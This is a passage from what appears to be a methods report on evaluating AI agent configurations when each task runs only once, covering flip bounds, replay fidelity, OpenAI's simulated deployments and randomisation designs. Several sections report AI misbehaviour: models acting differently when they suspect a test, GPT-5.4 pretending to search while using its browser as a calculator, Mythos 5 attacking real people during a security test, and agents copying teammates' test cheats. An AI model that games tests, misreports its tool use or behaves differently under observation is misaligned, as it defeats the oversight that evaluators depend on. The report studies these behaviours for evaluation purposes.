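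After random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This undermines the comparison even for the submitted tasks, because the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks the estimate probably understates how much AI speeds up these developers. This would follow if AI helps more with the tasks they kept back than with those they submitted. The developers thought it did, but developers in the first trial had been wrong about whether AI helped them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers weak support for the developers' view. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks for which developers had predicted a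 saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. However, TFD tried different thresholds, preferred one that made the difference large, and gives no measure of uncertainty.

Bounding the effect on all tasks requires knowing how much work is missing. Write v for the share of total working time, measured without AI, that the missing tasks would take. Then

overall change = (1 − v) × change on submitted tasks + v × change on missing tasks

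The survey is not enough to calculate v because it shows how many developers withheld some tasks, but not how many tasks they withheld. The withheld tasks may also be unusually long. If developers withheld 10% of tasks and each would take five times as long without AI as a typical submitted task, v would be 36%. The table treats the −4% estimate for the new developers as the change in total time on submitted tasks.

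| Change on the missing tasks | Overall change if v = 10% | Overall change if v = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| −100% (AI reduces their time to zero) | −13.6% | −32.8% |
| −90% (2 hours instead of 20) | −12.6% | −29.8% |
| −4% (as on submitted tasks) | −4.0% | −4.0% |
| 0% (AI makes no difference) | −3.6% | −2.8% |

AI can save at most 100% of the time a task takes, so the first row is a true limit. AI could slow the missing tasks down by any amount, so the last row assumes that it does not slow them down overall. With that assumption and v = 30%, including the confidence interval for the submitted tasks widens the range to −40.5% to +6.3%. The developers who never joined would need a separate calculation of the same kind.

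TFD instead gives a single figure of about 20% for the time saved, assuming that half the tasks and developers are missing and that the effects on them are near the top of the range seen in the trial. TFD deliberately uses values that favour a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess. The trial contains no data on the missing tasks, so the figure depends entirely on these assumptions.

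Narrower bounds would require a list of every task developers planned to do, written before they chose which to submit, with an estimate of how long each would take without AI. METR is considering trials with a fixed set of tasks, and shorter, possibly better-paid trials in which more people might accept random assignment for all their tasks. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would reduce the incentive to hold back individual tasks, but it would make developers who dislike working without AI even less likely to join.

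## Recovering the missing run by replay or simulation

The bounds so far assume that the second run of each input is missing. Sometimes an evaluator can supply it later by *replay*, which means restoring the situation in which the input arrived and running the other configuration there. If replay worked for every task, the evaluator could fill in the four-cell table by counting. But ordinary logs leave out much of the situation that replay has to restore.

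### What a replay has to restore

Suppose B failed to complete a customer's refund, and the operator wants to know how A would have handled it. A replay has to restore:

- the history that the agent could see, such as the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls
- the environment, such as the order database, the customer's balance and the date
- hidden process state, which the running software keeps in memory but may not write to the database, such as login credentials and open connections
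- the position of every random-number stream, because software that draws its random numbers from a fixed sequence has to resume at the same place in it

The evaluator also has to choose where the replay starts. If A takes over halfway through B's run, it starts with B's work, including any mistakes. The result shows what would have happened after a handover. To recover A's potential outcome, the replay has to start from the moment the request arrived.

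The restored environment must also respond to actions that the original run never took, which a recording cannot do. *The Replay Gap* measured how quickly recordings stop being useful by interrupting software agents partway through a task and letting a different model continue in a live copy of the environment. After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs departed from the recording at the first action, and only 3% to 8% of the recorded states still applied. The study also tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's own recorded run of the same task. Either the prediction or the real run was a success in only five cases, and the prediction was wrong in all five. There were so few of these cases because the models were weak and solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs.

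### Exact replay and replay in distribution

A replay is *exact* if the original configuration, restarted with the same random numbers, repeats its original run step for step. A replay matches *in distribution* if it produces each result as often as the live system would, even if individual runs differ. Which kind of match is needed depends on the question being asked.

| Question | What the replay has to match |
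|---|---|
| Which configuration succeeds more often? | How often each result occurs across all tasks |
| How much does a task's success probability change? | How often each result occurs on that task |
| How many tasks flip, including flips due to chance? | How often each result occurs on each task |
| Would A have completed this refund, given the same tool failures? | The original run itself |

A replay could reproduce the overall success rate exactly and still badly miscount flips, for example by making hard tasks easy and easy tasks hard.

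The refund example shows why the last question needs an exact replay. Suppose B failed because the payment service timed out, which happens on 10% of calls. In an exact replay, A gets the same timeout, and the operator sees whether it retries. With fresh random numbers, A probably won't get a timeout, so its success would be little evidence of how it would have handled one. Repeated replays with fresh random numbers would estimate A's success probability on this refund, but they wouldn't show what A would have done that afternoon.

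Even an exact replay becomes ambiguous once the configurations act differently. If one makes an extra tool call, every later random number may go to a different call. The evaluator then has to decide which random draws to match across the configurations, as with shared noise in token sampling.

### Identical snapshots that ran differently

*Replay fidelity* is how closely a replay under the original configuration reproduces the original run, according to a specified measure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp argue that evaluators should measure replay fidelity rather than assume it. Their experiment shows how an ordinary check can go wrong.

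They saved 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark for agents, and continued each one with a fixed script so that no language model could add randomness. The environment made tool calls fail at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. The saved states passed a common integrity test, since copies of each state had identical *hashes*, digital fingerprints that change if any recorded detail changes.

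Five restored copies of each of the 24 states also behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the live run in 9 states at the lower tool-failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The snapshots did not record the live run's position in its random number sequence, so each copy restarted the sequence and had the same tool failures as the other copies but different ones from the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every state matched the live run at both failure rates.

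Comparing copies with each other therefore cannot reveal what the snapshot leaves out. The comparison has to include the original run or one rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning. The rebuilt runs also matched in all 24 states.

Copies made from the incomplete snapshots diverged in 9 and 20 states, close to the 11 or so and 20 expected from unrelated random sequences, so they behaved much like runs with new random draws. They may still be good enough for estimating how often a script succeeds, but they cannot explain why one particular run failed.

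A check of the final grade would have missed the problem, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and the grade never changed. A language model might instead give up or choose another tool, which this experiment did not test.

Exact replay may not be available for commercial models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four repeated answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated model calls matched. Four comparisons are very few, but an outside evaluator can't assume that setting a seed makes a hosted model repeatable.

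### What weaker checks missed in AppWorld

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce all 71 failed runs in a set of recordings from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone, email, music and payment apps. A 2024 version of GPT-4o produced the original runs. Liu and Lu re-ran the recorded code without calling any model, so the model's age matters little here.

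With the benchmark's declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched the recording in printed output, database changes and final verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. The gap depends heavily on what the evaluator compares.

| What has to match | Runs reproduced, declared settings | Runs reproduced, generator reset at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database and verdict | 42 | 68 |
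| Database and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the mismatches under the declared settings looked harmless. In 25 of the 29, the printed output differed because login tokens had different expiry times, and at least 24 of these runs still ended with the right database and verdict. But the audit held the agent's code fixed, whereas a live agent reads the printed text and could react to a change in it.

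The other four runs had the right output and the right verdict but different data in the phone app, so checking only the verdict missed all four. When every run is a failure, a run can fail again without reproducing much of what happened the first time.

Even the strictest check missed some differences between the reconstructions. Liu and Lu took one run that passed it under both settings and added new steps at the end. A request for a password-reset code got the same reply in both reconstructions, but the apps stored different codes because the random-number generators were at different positions. The reconstructions also held different login credentials, which the database does not record. When a short program logged out and then tried to change a playlist with an earlier credential, one reconstruction allowed the change and the other refused it.

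Liu and Lu chose these extra steps to expose hidden differences, so the steps do not show how often such differences matter. They are still very relevant to comparing configurations, because a replacement will usually take steps that the original run did not, and those steps may depend on state that the original run never used.

### Replaying the original action too

Even a perfect restoration does not make the logged outcome a fair comparison for the new run. If a failed task succeeds when the evaluator replays it under another configuration, the original configuration might also have succeeded on a second attempt.

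Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build a control for this into a benchmark of failure diagnosis. A model reads the record of an agent's failed run, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The benchmark then scores the proposal as follows:

1. It repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every response from the environment is identical to the original, byte for byte.
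2. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue, five times.
3. It restores the same state, carries out the agent's original action instead, and again lets the agent continue five times.
4. It subtracts the success rate in step 3 from the success rate in step 2.

Step 3 serves as a placebo, measuring the agent's own chance of recovering along with any effect of the restart. If the replacement action led to success in four of five continuations and the original action in one of five, the diagnosis would score 60 points instead of 80. The best of the 13 models in the study, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points.

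The control mattered even for choosing the test cases. Canale and Soulis began with 78 runs on tasks that an agent had failed at least twice in three attempts, plus 65 successful runs. They kept only the failures that rarely became successes on replay and the successes that nearly always remained successes. This removed 16 failures and 24 successes, so more than a third of the logged successes were unreliable.

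The same control works for two configurations. In the running example, B failed 75 of its 500 tasks. Suppose the operator replays all 75 under A, and A completes 45. If B's outcomes vary as much as Wang's formula implies, B would also complete about 32 of the 75 on a second attempt, so only the remaining 13 or so completions are evidence of a difference between the configurations.

*The Replay Gap* also used this kind of control, restarting each interrupted task with the same model. The outcome changed five times, always after a switch to a different model, and never in the 359 restarts with the same model. This shows that the restoration was good, but there were too few successes to lose or gain for a useful estimate of a flip rate.

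### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI applies a form of replay to old ChatGPT conversations before it releases a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
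3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and treat the rates as forecasts for the new model.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

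The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would match the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many of the rates barely changed. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the 9 others.

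The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real traffic contained 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which is the same idea as replaying the original action. The simulated rates should then have matched the real ones, but the largest errors remained. Most of the error therefore came from the simulated environment, not from a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

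OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million.

#### Simulated tools

Agents that edit files or send requests cannot safely repeat those actions on live systems, and operators would especially want to avoid this with an unreleased model. A second language model can simulate the tools' responses instead. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

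A third model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. But the original session helps least when the new model takes a very different path, and those are often the runs in which a changed outcome matters most.

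#### Public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that a sample of this size can reveal behaviours with rates down to about 0.001%, which is one expected case in the sample. They also found that errors in the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting completed work, were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little of the work in which these failures arise.

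### Why accurate rates do not give the pairs

Even a perfect forecast of a misbehaviour rate would not show how the configurations differ on each input. The labelling model classed 17.8 per 100,000 replies as hateful in GPT-5.2's traffic and 39.0 in GPT-5.4's. If both rates applied to the same conversations, the earlier bounds for rare behaviours would put the number of new violations between 21.2 and 39.0 per 100,000. It would be 21.2 if GPT-5.4 repeated all of GPT-5.2's violations and 39.0 if it repeated none of them.

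Williams and colleagues report only these two rates, but OpenAI's data would also allow a paired comparison. Each stored conversation has the old model's reply, and the simulation adds the new model's reply to the same message. An evaluator with access to the data could pair these replies, use repeated runs of the old model as a control, and count how many acceptable replies became unacceptable.

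Such a count would describe single replies in old conversations, but it would not recover the missing outcomes in live traffic after the release, where users see only the new model and respond to what it writes. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it does not show whether the customer would eventually have received the refund. Simulating further replies did not noticeably improve the rate forecasts, but a rate can be accurate even when many individual simulations are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

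Simulated customers provide even less evidence about individual inputs. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) test customer-service agents for Nubank, a bank, on invented customers with simulated tools. Across four versions of one agent, average scores in simulation closely followed those in production. But no invented customer corresponds to a particular real one, so the simulation cannot supply the missing run for a real input. Nubank uses the simulations to choose promising versions and then runs a randomized test on real customers. One model chosen this way raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 8.8 percentage points.

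The simulated customers also need checking. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites evidence that language models playing users tend to be too cooperative, which makes agents look more capable than they are. This may do little harm to a comparison if it favours A and B equally, but it could easily favour the configuration that copes worse with difficult people.

### When the model suspects a test

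A replay can restore every file and random number and still differ from the live run, because the model may notice that it is in a test. The evaluator may not be able to tell when this happens. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Real conversations seem to raise much less suspicion than invented ones. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all records from traditional evaluations. This is encouraging for chat, but GPT-5.2 is no longer a recent model. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a later warning from OpenAI that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal a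 simulation even when it starts from a real conversation.

The same article describes an OpenAI study in which models behaved worse when they suspected a test. Six models took a test of whether they respect warnings, and their success rates were between 10 and 37 percentage points lower than in roughly comparable real coding sessions. They succeeded in 61% of the attempts in which they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 23% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for test awareness simply by assuming that models behave worse in real use.

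The effect can also differ between the two configurations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the environment was part of a benchmark.

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 cheats | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 cheats | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 | 23 points | 46 points |
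| Runs in which only 5.2 would cheat | 0% to 34% | 0% to 7% |

The line doubles the apparent improvement. It also lowers the upper limit on new cheating from 34% to 7%, so a replay that resembled a benchmark could make the replacement look much safer than it is. The result comes from a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Replacements tend to be more aware of tests than the models they replace. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether those choices made the model look better or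 worse, or by how much.

During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Nobody could repeat the incident, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied simulated versions of it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which was true in the replications but false in the original incident. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

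An evaluator who has live runs of both configurations can check for this kind of bias by replaying some of A's tasks under A and some of B's under B, then comparing each configuration's replayed behaviour with its live behaviour. Checking only A would miss a distortion that affects only B.

### When only some tasks can be replayed

Most evaluators will be able to replay only some tasks. Suppose replay works for 60% of tasks, and 4% of these are negative flips. The other 40% can be run only once. A coin toss assigned each of these to configuration A or B, and the success rates were 80% for A and 85% for B.

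| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Negative flips within the group | Negative flips as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 60% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Not replayable | 40% | 0% to 15% | 0% to 6% |
| All | 100% | | 2.4% to 8.4% |

More generally, if r is the share of tasks that can be replayed, n is the share of negative flips among them, and a and b are the success rates on the remaining tasks, the overall share N satisfies

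rn + (1 − r) max(0, a − b) ≤ N ≤ rn + (1 − r) min(a, 1 − b)

The range is 6 percentage points wide, compared with 15 for a stream with the same success rates and no replay. Making 80% of tasks replayable would reduce the width to 3 points if the success rates on the non-replayable tasks stayed the same. Information about task type could narrow the range further.

The calculation assumes the 4% is correct. If B's replayed outcome could be wrong on up to 3% of the replayed tasks, the true share of negative flips among them could be from 1% to 7%, and the overall range would widen to between 0.6% and 10.2%. High replay fidelity under A does not by itself justify a small allowance for replay error under B, because B may use parts of the environment that A never used.

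As with task features, the evaluator must decide which tasks count as replayable before running them. Suppose a refund can be replayed only if the live run did not pay it. All the successful runs would then fall in the non-replayable group, where both configurations would appear to succeed every time. The formula would put the number of negative flips in that group at zero, even if B would have failed many of the refunds that A paid. Sorting tasks by type in advance avoids this error.

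The 4% figure lies inside the range, but it is right for the full set of tasks only if the tasks that cannot be replayed also have a 4% rate. With success rates of 80% and 85%, this would require a correlation of about 0.56 between the outcomes of A and B. If the outcomes were independent on the tasks that cannot be replayed, the overall share would be 7.2%.

The features of a task that prevent replay are also likely to affect how configurations fail on it. In the AppWorld audit, the declared settings reproduced all 41 runs with at most one login, but only 1 of the 30 with more. They reproduced 4 of the 24 long runs and none of the 20 that used several apps. An evaluator who studied only the reproducible runs would have learned nothing about work across several apps, where a new model might fail in different ways. Tasks that involve live users or irreversible payments raise the same problem,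 because they are the hardest to replay and often the ones where failure does the most harm.

The only obstacle to replaying some tasks is that nobody kept the necessary records. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) checked a small set of agent records for the information needed to replay a task with changed permissions or monitoring, and found it in none of them. So evaluators who want to replay a task usually have to arrange to save its state before it runs.

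## Designing an evaluation in which each input is used once

An evaluator has to make several choices before a task runs, including whether to save the task's state, what to record about it, how to assign it to a configuration, and whether to let it share anything with other tasks. These choices largely determine how narrow the bounds can be.

### Recording features and repeating one configuration

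The most useful features predict the result under either configuration. If a feature predicts A's live result correctly on 95% of tasks, the range for negative flips cannot be wider than 5 percentage points, whatever B does. An evaluator can therefore narrow the bounds by repeating A alone, for example by running A on each task in a sandbox before the live run, even if B cannot run in the sandbox.

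Randomness in the output limits how much one extra run can help. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, ran agents based on three GPT-5.6 models twice on each of 87 command-line tasks. For each model, between 16 and 19 tasks passed in exactly one of two identical attempts, so one attempt predicted the other on only about 80% of tasks. That accuracy guarantees a width of no more than about 20 points, which doesn't help when B's failure rate already limits the width to 15. Several attempts per task would predict the live run better, but they cannot remove its randomness.

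Repeated runs also provide the same-configuration baseline for a flip rate. If reruns of A change 16% of results, repeating 200 tasks estimates that rate to within about 5 percentage points. But the repeats do not count as extra tasks. Agarwal and Jain average the attempts on each task and base their margins of error on the number of tasks.

### Randomising within groups

In *stratified assignment*, the evaluator divides the tasks into groups and randomises within each one. Suppose the running example has 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, with the success rates given earlier. Sending exactly half of each type to each configuration lowers the standard error of the average difference from 2.4 points to 1.6, if the analysis accounts for the groups. When the groups are large, assigning tasks by coin toss and weighting the groups afterwards lowers it nearly as much. Stratifying matters more for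 small groups, because separate coin tosses would send all the tasks in a group of six to the same configuration about 3% of the time.

The simplest analysis, comparing overall success rates, works only if every type of task is split between A and B in the same proportion. Suppose the evaluator sends 80% of the hard tasks to B but splits the easy ones equally. B's overall success rate would be 80.7% and A's 89.5%, although B is 5 points better on the full set of tasks. To correct this, the evaluator can calculate each configuration's success rate separately for easy and hard tasks, then weight the two rates by each type's share of the full set.

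In *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom (2026) find a similar pattern for bounds that account for missing outcomes. The usual bounds remain valid when the splits are equal, although the conventional standard errors can be too large. They are invalid when the splits are unequal, and Ferman and colleagues replace them with a weighted version.

### What matched pairs can reveal

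A *matched pair* is two similar inputs, one for each configuration. Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, proves that a matched-pair design gives the most precise estimate of the average difference between configurations among all stratified designs that split every group equally. The best pairs come from sorting the inputs by the sum of their expected outcomes under the two configurations and pairing neighbours. In simulations based on 10 published experiments, pairing people by their earlier value of the main outcome lowered the standard error by 10% on average and by up to 34%.

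The two results in a pair come from different tasks, so a pair in which A succeeds and B fails is not necessarily a negative flip. If the evaluator paired tasks at random, 12% of pairs would show this pattern even if B solved every task that A solves. Pairing easy tasks with easy ones and hard tasks with hard ones lowers the figure to 5%, which is the share of negative flips there would be if A's and B's outcomes were independent within each type. Counting such pairs as flips therefore assumes that the two outcomes are independent among tasks with the same matching features.

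Gadbury et al. (2004), in *Individual Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes*, propose a way to measure how far the pairs can be trusted. Some pairs receive the same treatment twice, which shows how often two matched units differ anyway. Mascha and Albert (2006), in *Properties Of Bound Estimators On Treatment Effect Heterogeneity For Binary Outcomes*, give the resulting bounds. In the terms used here, they are

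g − m ≤ N ≤ g + m

where N is the share of negative flips and g is the share of mixed pairs in which A succeeds and B fails. To find m, the evaluator takes the share of A-only pairs with differing results and the same share for B-only pairs, and halves the smaller one. The reasoning is that using a partner's result in place of a task's own can change the answer only if the two tasks would differ under the same configuration.

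With pairs matched on task type, A-only pairs differ 7.5% of the time and B-only pairs 17.5%, so m is 3.75% and N lies between 1.25% and 8.75%. The success rates within each type give a narrower range, 2% to 6%. The pair method is useful when groups, such as two support requests about the same fault, are too small to give reliable success rates.

Closer matching can narrow the bounds considerably. In one of Mascha and Albert's simulations, the success rates were 45% and 55%, and the new treatment harmed 40% of people. The success rates alone put the share harmed between 0% and 45%. Grouping people who were only slightly alike (a within-group correlation of 0.15) narrowed the range to 2% to 44%, and grouping very similar people (0.85) narrowed it to 33% to 41%. With only 20 groups, though, the stated 95% intervals in some cases contained both true bounds in just 75% of simulations.

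A pure matched-pair design gives a more precise average, but it can't provide these bounds because it has no same-configuration pairs. Using groups of four similar tasks, with two sent to each configuration, avoids most of this trade-off. Each group contains one A-only pair, one B-only pair and four mixed pairs. Bai also found that groups of four matched on several features gave more precise averages than pairs matched only on the earlier outcome.

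### Crossover and switchback designs

In a *crossover* design, each user works with one configuration for a period and then with the other, in random order. Each task still runs only once. Because each user tries both configurations, differences between users don't add error to the estimated average difference between configurations. With enough tasks per user, the design also shows which users do worse with B. It does not show which tasks would have turned out differently with the other configuration, because each user brings different tasks to the two periods.

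Crossovers assume that the first configuration leaves nothing behind that affects the second period. Such an effect is called *carry-over*. The usual estimate is half the difference between the change among users who switch from A to B and the change among those who switch from B to A. This cancels any general change between the periods, but leaves

estimate = true effect + ½ × (carry-over from A − carry-over from B)

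Suppose A writes notes that raise later success by 6 points, and B writes none. Users who start with A go from 80% to 91% when they switch to B, and users who start with B go from 85% to 80% when they switch to A. The estimate of B's advantage is half of 11 + 5, or 8 points, instead of the true 5, because A's notes raised B's success rate in the first group.

To test for carry-over, the evaluator can keep some users on the same configuration throughout. In the second period, B would succeed 91% of the time for users who previously had A and 85% for those who previously had B. This test compares different users, so it needs many of them, and a non-significant result is weak evidence against carry-over. The first period alone is an ordinary randomised experiment and remains valid with or without carry-over. An evaluator who doubts the assumption of no carry-over should plan from the start to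 use only that period, because choosing the analysis after seeing the test result can bias the estimate.

A *switchback* design alternates the whole service between A and B in blocks of time, in random order. It suits tasks that compete for a shared queue, stock or budget, because all tasks running at the same time use the same configuration. It assumes that each block's effects fade within a known time, so the evaluator can discard the start of the next block. The evaluator can test this assumption by comparing B blocks that follow A with B blocks that follow B. The blocks are the units, so two weeks of four-hour blocks provide 84 units, however many tasks they contain.

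An agent with persistent memory breaks both designs. Its notes last until something deletes them, so no waiting period is long enough. A task's outcome may then depend on which configuration handled every earlier task, and ten earlier tasks have 1,024 possible histories. There are three practical remedies, and each measures something different:

- Restoring the same memory before every task compares the configurations without any learning.
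- Giving each configuration its own copy of the memory keeps their notes apart, but each one learns from only half the tasks.
- Keeping each user on one configuration throughout comes closest to a full switch, but leaves fewer independent units.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measures carry-over between problems in agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so they could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat while working on the first problem. 70% of them cheated on a second problem, where no cheat was shown, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no teammate's work on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be chance. Clearing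 the conversation removed most of the carry-over here, but a memory that stores full transcripts might preserve it.

### When agents influence one another

Vaid's main results concern *interference* between agents working at the same time. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submitted code, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents in the same team also shared a problem, which could explain part of that gap, but in experiments with planted records, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The 44% was high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which by itself encouraged cheating.

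In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time.

Suppose an evaluator assigns A or B separately to each agent in a team of four. The task's outcome when a given agent runs B can then depend on which of eight combinations of A and B its three teammates are running. Comparing the average outcomes for A and B can also mislead. If agents running B start cheating and agents running A copy them, the logged cheating rates may be similar for both, even though a team running only A would hardly cheat.

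Assigning whole teams solves this. Each task again has two potential outcomes, one if the entire team runs A and one if it runs B, and the earlier bounds apply to them. Teams must not share a code repository, memory or chat with one another, or the same problem arises between teams.

Randomising whole teams rather than individual tasks reduces the effective sample size. If 1,000 tasks come from teams of ten and outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much precision as 270 independent tasks (1,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3). Pairing similar teams before randomising recovers some precision. *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Matched-Pair Cluster Randomized Trials* (2014) describes this design for medical practices, where each practice and all its patients receive the same intervention.

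Tasks can also be related without interfering with one another. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran two versions of the software around a coding model on the same 169 tasks, and the number solved rose from 43 to 72. The increase was highly significant when Lewis treated each task as a separate unit, but not significant when Lewis treated each code repository as one unit and corrected for multiple tests.

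### Alibaba's customer service experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned workers, not chats, to two groups. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent on simple chats, which made up 5.8% of the total, and handled the rest themselves. Workers in the other group handled every chat themselves.

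The AI agent shortened the simple chats by about 17% and lowered their customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.09 points on the other chats, which no AI handled, apparently because workers had more attention to spare. If Alibaba had randomised chats within each worker's queue, this spillover would also have affected the comparison chats, and the evaluator could not have separated it from the AI's direct effect.

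Assignment by worker limits the conclusions in other ways:

- The experiment measures the effect of giving a worker the system. It does not measure the effect of moving one chat to the AI while everything else stays the same.
- The 647 workers are the independent units, so Wang and colleagues calculate their standard errors by worker. Hundreds of thousands of chats make the result look more precise than it is.
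- Some interference between workers may remain. Customers contacted the platform again about the same issue after 43% of chats, and the second chat may have gone to a worker in the other group.

The study's claims about different kinds of AI failure are less well supported. When the AI handed over a chat because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats with workers who had no AI. Wang and colleagues matched these chats on 12 recorded characteristics, but customers become frustrated with the AI only after the chat begins, so grouping chats by frustration breaks the rule that features must be fixed before the run. The frustrated customers may have been harder to please anyway. The 0.41-point fall does not have this weakness, because Alibaba classified chats as simple in the same way for both groups.

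As in the sales-agent trial, the averages don't show how many customers fared worse. If 43% of chats led to another contact under both systems, the share that would be resolved under the first system but not the second could be anywhere from 0% to 43%.

### How many tasks the bounds require

The number of tasks needed to estimate an average depends on the variation in both configurations, but the number needed for one end of an interval depends only on the success rates used to calculate that end. In the running example, the upper end for negative flips without task features is B's failure rate, so A's runs do not make it more precise. The table gives the total number of tasks, split equally between A and B, needed to estimate each quantity to within 2 points with 95% confidence.

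| Quantity | Without task type | With task type |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 5,520 | 2,400 |
| Upper end for negative flips | 2,450 | 1,080 |
| Width that remains with unlimited data | 15 points | 4 points |

Estimating the upper end takes fewer than half as many tasks as estimating the average. Recording the task type also reduces the width by 11 points, which no number of extra tasks could do.

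Establishing the lower end can require many more tasks. It is above zero only because B does 2.5 points worse on easy tasks. An evaluator would need about 710 easy tasks under each configuration for an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a one-sided 5% test. With 400 under each, the chance is about 59%.

Cheng and colleagues calculate sample sizes separately for the upper and lower bounds, using whichever term of the formula determines each one. Their simpler method fails when two terms are equal, as noted earlier for equal success rates. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the terms in advance, perhaps using a pilot study. They might choose B's failure rate on easy tasks and A's success rate on hard ones for the upper bound, and A's lead on easy tasks alone for the lower. As with Kallus's estimator, a poor choice only widens the bounds, and the ordinary standard errors apply.

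### A protocol for the running example

Suppose an operator wants to know how many tasks B would break, and has 1,000 tasks to spend, 800 easy and 200 hard. Before the first run, the evaluator should:

1. Define success, list every task considered for the evaluation (including any left out), and state when a crashed run may be replaced.
2. Check what the tasks share. If they share memory or a repository, whole teams or users become the units. The calculations below assume that they share nothing.
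3. Record each task's type and any other features, such as the result of a sandbox run of A.
4. Shuffle the tasks within each type in groups of four, sending two to A and two to B. This also works when tasks arrive one at a time.
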